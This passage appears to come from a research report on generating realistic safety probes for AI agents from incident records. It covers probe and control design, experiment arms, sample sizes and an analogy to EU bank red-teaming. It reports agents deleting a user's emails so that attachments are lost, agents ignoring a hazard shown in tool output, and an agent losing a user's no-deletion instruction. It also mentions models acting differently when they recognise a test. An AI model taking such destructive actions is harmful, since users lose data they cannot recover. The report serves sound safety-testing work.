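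The count reproduces an important detail of the iCloud case. In that replication, the placeholders could pass the user's own check, and neither commercial agent noticed the problem.

The probe still needs to include evidence that an attentive assistant could notice, such as a 40-megabyte archive of a nine-gigabyte mailbox. Such evidence wouldn't necessarily make the probe too easy. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* found that the agent had already read a tool output showing the hazard in 64 of 164 harmful sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but didn't name the hazard before acting in any of the 164. However, the probe should not include a message explaining that deletion would destroy the attachments, because such warnings greatly reduced harm for some models.

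In the matched control, the mail program has already downloaded the attachments, so the archive is complete and deleting the originals does no damage. Everything else stays the same. Two scripts then test the pair before any model does:

| Script | Probe | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Exports, counts and deletes | loses the attachments | loses nothing |
| Downloads the attachments first | loses nothing | loses nothing |

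If either script gives a different result, the generator repairs or discards the probe. A program checks whether harm occurred by trying to open every attachment from the archive or the server.

The target model then works through each version several times. If it loses attachments in 4 of 10 probe sessions and none of 10 control sessions, the estimated effect of the hazard is 40 percentage points. If the hazard made no difference, a result at least that strong would occur about 4% of the time.

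The generator should keep a valid probe even if the target model passes it. Keeping only the probes that the model fails would start the loop that made automated attackers repeat similar attacks, and the company would lose tests that its next model might fail.

### Discarding duplicates

An LLM could easily write fifty versions of this probe, with different users, years and file formats. They would look varied and test the same thing. The generator should treat two probes as duplicates if they have the same hazard, missing check and harm. An archive with no attachments and one that contains only links to them on the server would then count as one class. The OpenClaw mechanism would be another, although it also involves deleted emails. (A tester who wants to know whether a developer has merely patched a published example should keep a few rewordings on purpose.)

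The target model's behaviour can reveal finer differences. The ROGUE-AI team returned to the first harmful step in each of 208 harmful sessions and had the same model choose that step again five times, with one detail changed. In 53 sessions, a warning about the hazard at least halved the harm, whether the warning came early or late, so the model had apparently not seen the danger. In another 42, the model usually repeated the harmful step, and no change halved the harm, not even a warning immediately before the step. Better information might fix the first kind of failure, but the second probably requires blocking the action itself.

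These finer classes depend on the model, though. DeepSeek-V4-Flash ignored the hazard in this way in 22 of its 49 harmful sessions, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in none of its 34. The classes help explain one model's results, but the rule for discarding duplicates should depend only on the probe, or the test set would change with every model.

### The missing experiment

A generator like this might write good probes simply because it has a capable model and strict checks. To find out what the incidents contribute, researchers could give the same generator five different kinds of prompt, or arms:

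- no examples;
- the same few incidents every time;
- incidents drawn at random from the corpus for each prompt;
- the incidents whose text is most similar to the description of the product;
- the incidents whose mechanisms match the product.

Each arm differs from the one before it in one main respect:

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| No examples and fixed examples | Whether showing real incidents helps |
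| Fixed and random examples | Whether changing the incidents between prompts helps |
| Random examples and nearest neighbours | Whether similar text helps |
| Nearest neighbours and mechanism matches | Whether mechanism is a better guide than text |

The SMART study by Wang and colleagues couldn't separate these effects because several things changed at once. The experiment can separate them only if the four arms with examples use the same corpus, show the same number of incidents and present them in the same format. If the mechanism arm had five-field records and the nearest-neighbour arm had news articles, the better format could explain any difference in results. The fixed arm also needs several sets of incidents, because a single set could be unusually good or bad.

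The nearest-neighbour arm should use a good search program so that the comparison with the mechanism arm is fair. At Ericsson, searching with embeddings alone gave a mean reciprocal rank of 0.56. Adding word matching and using another model to reorder the best results raised it to 0.82.

Each arm would have to supply the same number of valid probes for each product, and the researchers would report separately how many attempts each arm needed.

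#### A cut-off date

An incident-based generator should produce probes that anticipate failures not yet in its corpus. To test this, researchers would limit the corpus to incidents reported before a chosen date and compare the probes with incidents reported later. The generator's training data must also end before that date, or its probes may repeat later incidents it was trained on.

The choice of date makes a big difference. ROGUE-AI's catalogue of eligible incidents would split like this at the end of 2025:

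| | In the corpus (2025) | For scoring (January–October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| With an attacker | 50 | 59 |
| Without an attacker | 13 | 77 |
| Total | 63 | 136 |

The generator would have to anticipate 77 accidents from only 13. This test would be hard but realistic, because testers in early 2026 had little more information.

#### Three scores

For the first score, judges who don't know which arm wrote a probe decide whether it has the same mechanism as a later incident. An arm's score is the share of later incidents that its probes anticipated. Matching by broad category would make it too easy to score well. The largest class in the catalogue, prompt injection against coding agents, contains 27 incidents, and almost any generator would write a probe for it. The researchers should also report the score separately for mechanisms absent from the corpus, where retrieval helps least.

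The second score is realism. Raters would see generated probes mixed with rebuilt real incidents and judge how likely each situation is in ordinary use. This would require more than two raters, given how often Ericsson's two experts disagreed.

The third score is harm above control, measured on the same target models for every arm. A good probe needs to score well on both harm and realism, because an arm could score well on harm alone with strange situations that no user would create, or on realism alone with situations that every model handles safely.

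### How many cases it would take

Suppose 20% of the probes in one arm cause harm above control, and 30% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none, each arm needs

$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

cases, where $p_1=0.2$, $p_2=0.3$ and $\bar p$ is their average. This gives about 293 per arm, or 1,465 for all five. A stricter threshold that allows for the four comparisons in the table would raise the number to about 417 per arm.

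The cases have to be independent. Running one probe a hundred times gives an accurate result for that probe, but the runs still count as one case. Fifty rewordings of the missing-attachments case would add little more.

Inventing enough products and tasks for the harm score is feasible. At ROGUE-AI's average of $3.28 per replication, 1,465 probes would cost about $4,800, plus the raters' time. But many of the probes would still be related if they all came from the same 63 incidents.

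The forecasting score is harder to measure precisely because researchers can't produce more incidents on demand. The 136 later incidents in ROGUE-AI's catalogue would be enough to distinguish 20% from about 35%, but not from 30%. The Registry is larger but has only 92 failures without an attacker, and the researchers would have to divide these between the corpus and the scoring.

Many of the records are also related to each other. In Kumar and colleagues' main group of 336 records, the share involving real harm has a 95% confidence interval of 20–29%, assuming the records are independent. When they resampled whole sources instead of single records, the interval widened to 15–38%, about as wide as 50 independent records would give.

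Scoring every arm on the same later incidents would reduce the number needed if the arms usually anticipate the same ones, because only the incidents on which they disagree affect the comparison. Suppose one arm anticipates 13% of incidents that the other misses, and the other anticipates 3% that the first misses. About 123 independent incidents would then be enough to detect the ten-point difference. A first experiment with existing records could therefore be worthwhile, as long as nobody takes a null result as proof that retrieval doesn't help.

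### Probes without precedent

Even perfect retrieval can return only incidents in the corpus. If a quarter of next year's failures have new mechanisms, a generator that only adapts old incidents can cover at most three-quarters of that year's failures.

The share of new incidents that will fall into a class missing from ROGUE-AI's catalogue is unknown, but a standard statistical method, the Good–Turing estimate, gives a rough figure. It divides the number of classes seen exactly once by the total number of observations. The catalogue has 14 such classes and 199 incidents, so the estimate is about 7%. This is probably too low. The method assumes that the mix of incidents stays the same, but accidents rose from a fifth of the catalogue's incidents in 2025 to more than half in 2026. The classes are also broad enough to contain many different mechanisms.

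When European banks test their defences, staff who expect an attack are more alert than usual, much as a language model may behave differently when it recognises a test. EU law requires financial firms selected by the authorities to undergo threat-led penetration testing, in which hired testers attack their live systems. According to Regulation Tomorrow, these tests must take place at least once every three years. For this reason, most of the firm's staff don't know about the test.

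Before the attack, a separate company studies who might target the bank and how, then proposes scenarios. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) requires the bank to select at least three. At most one may be "non-threat-led", and that one may be based on a "forward-looking and potentially fictive threat".

These rules follow TIBER-EU, a European Central Bank (ECB) framework whose optional forward-looking scenario is called "scenario-X". The other scenarios should draw on real attacks, but testers "should not simply mimic scenarios seen in the past" and should instead combine the methods of several attackers (ECB, 2025). The ECB's *TIBER-EU Targeted Threat Intelligence Report Guidance* (2025) adds that scenarios shouldn't rely on historical data alone, and that the company proposing them should consider what attackers will do next. Under this guidance, the company should generally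 propose at least six scenarios to choose from.

The banking rules set a maximum for speculative scenarios and no minimum, so they are a precedent for basing most tests on evidence while allowing some speculative ones. They don't show that one in three is the right proportion. AI testers have reasons to use a higher proportion of speculative scenarios, since their records are shorter and their systems change faster. Bank tests also concern deliberate attacks, whereas most of the real-world harm in ROGUE-AI's catalogue had no attacker.

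Spending a third of the budget on probes without precedent might be a reasonable start. Testers could write some of these by considering what a new ability of the product, such as making payments, could damage. They could write others by combining known failures, as the ECB recommends for attacks. In one such probe for the email assistant, the user could forbid any deletion before a colleague has checked the archive. The inbox could be so long that the assistant loses this instruction, as OpenClaw did, and the archive would lack its attachments. Both failures have precedents, but their combination may not.

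The experiment could later replace the guess of a third with evidence. If the arm without examples anticipated many incidents that the mechanism arm missed, it would make sense to spend more of the budget on unprecedented probes. If it anticipated almost none, the money would be better spent on improving the incident records.
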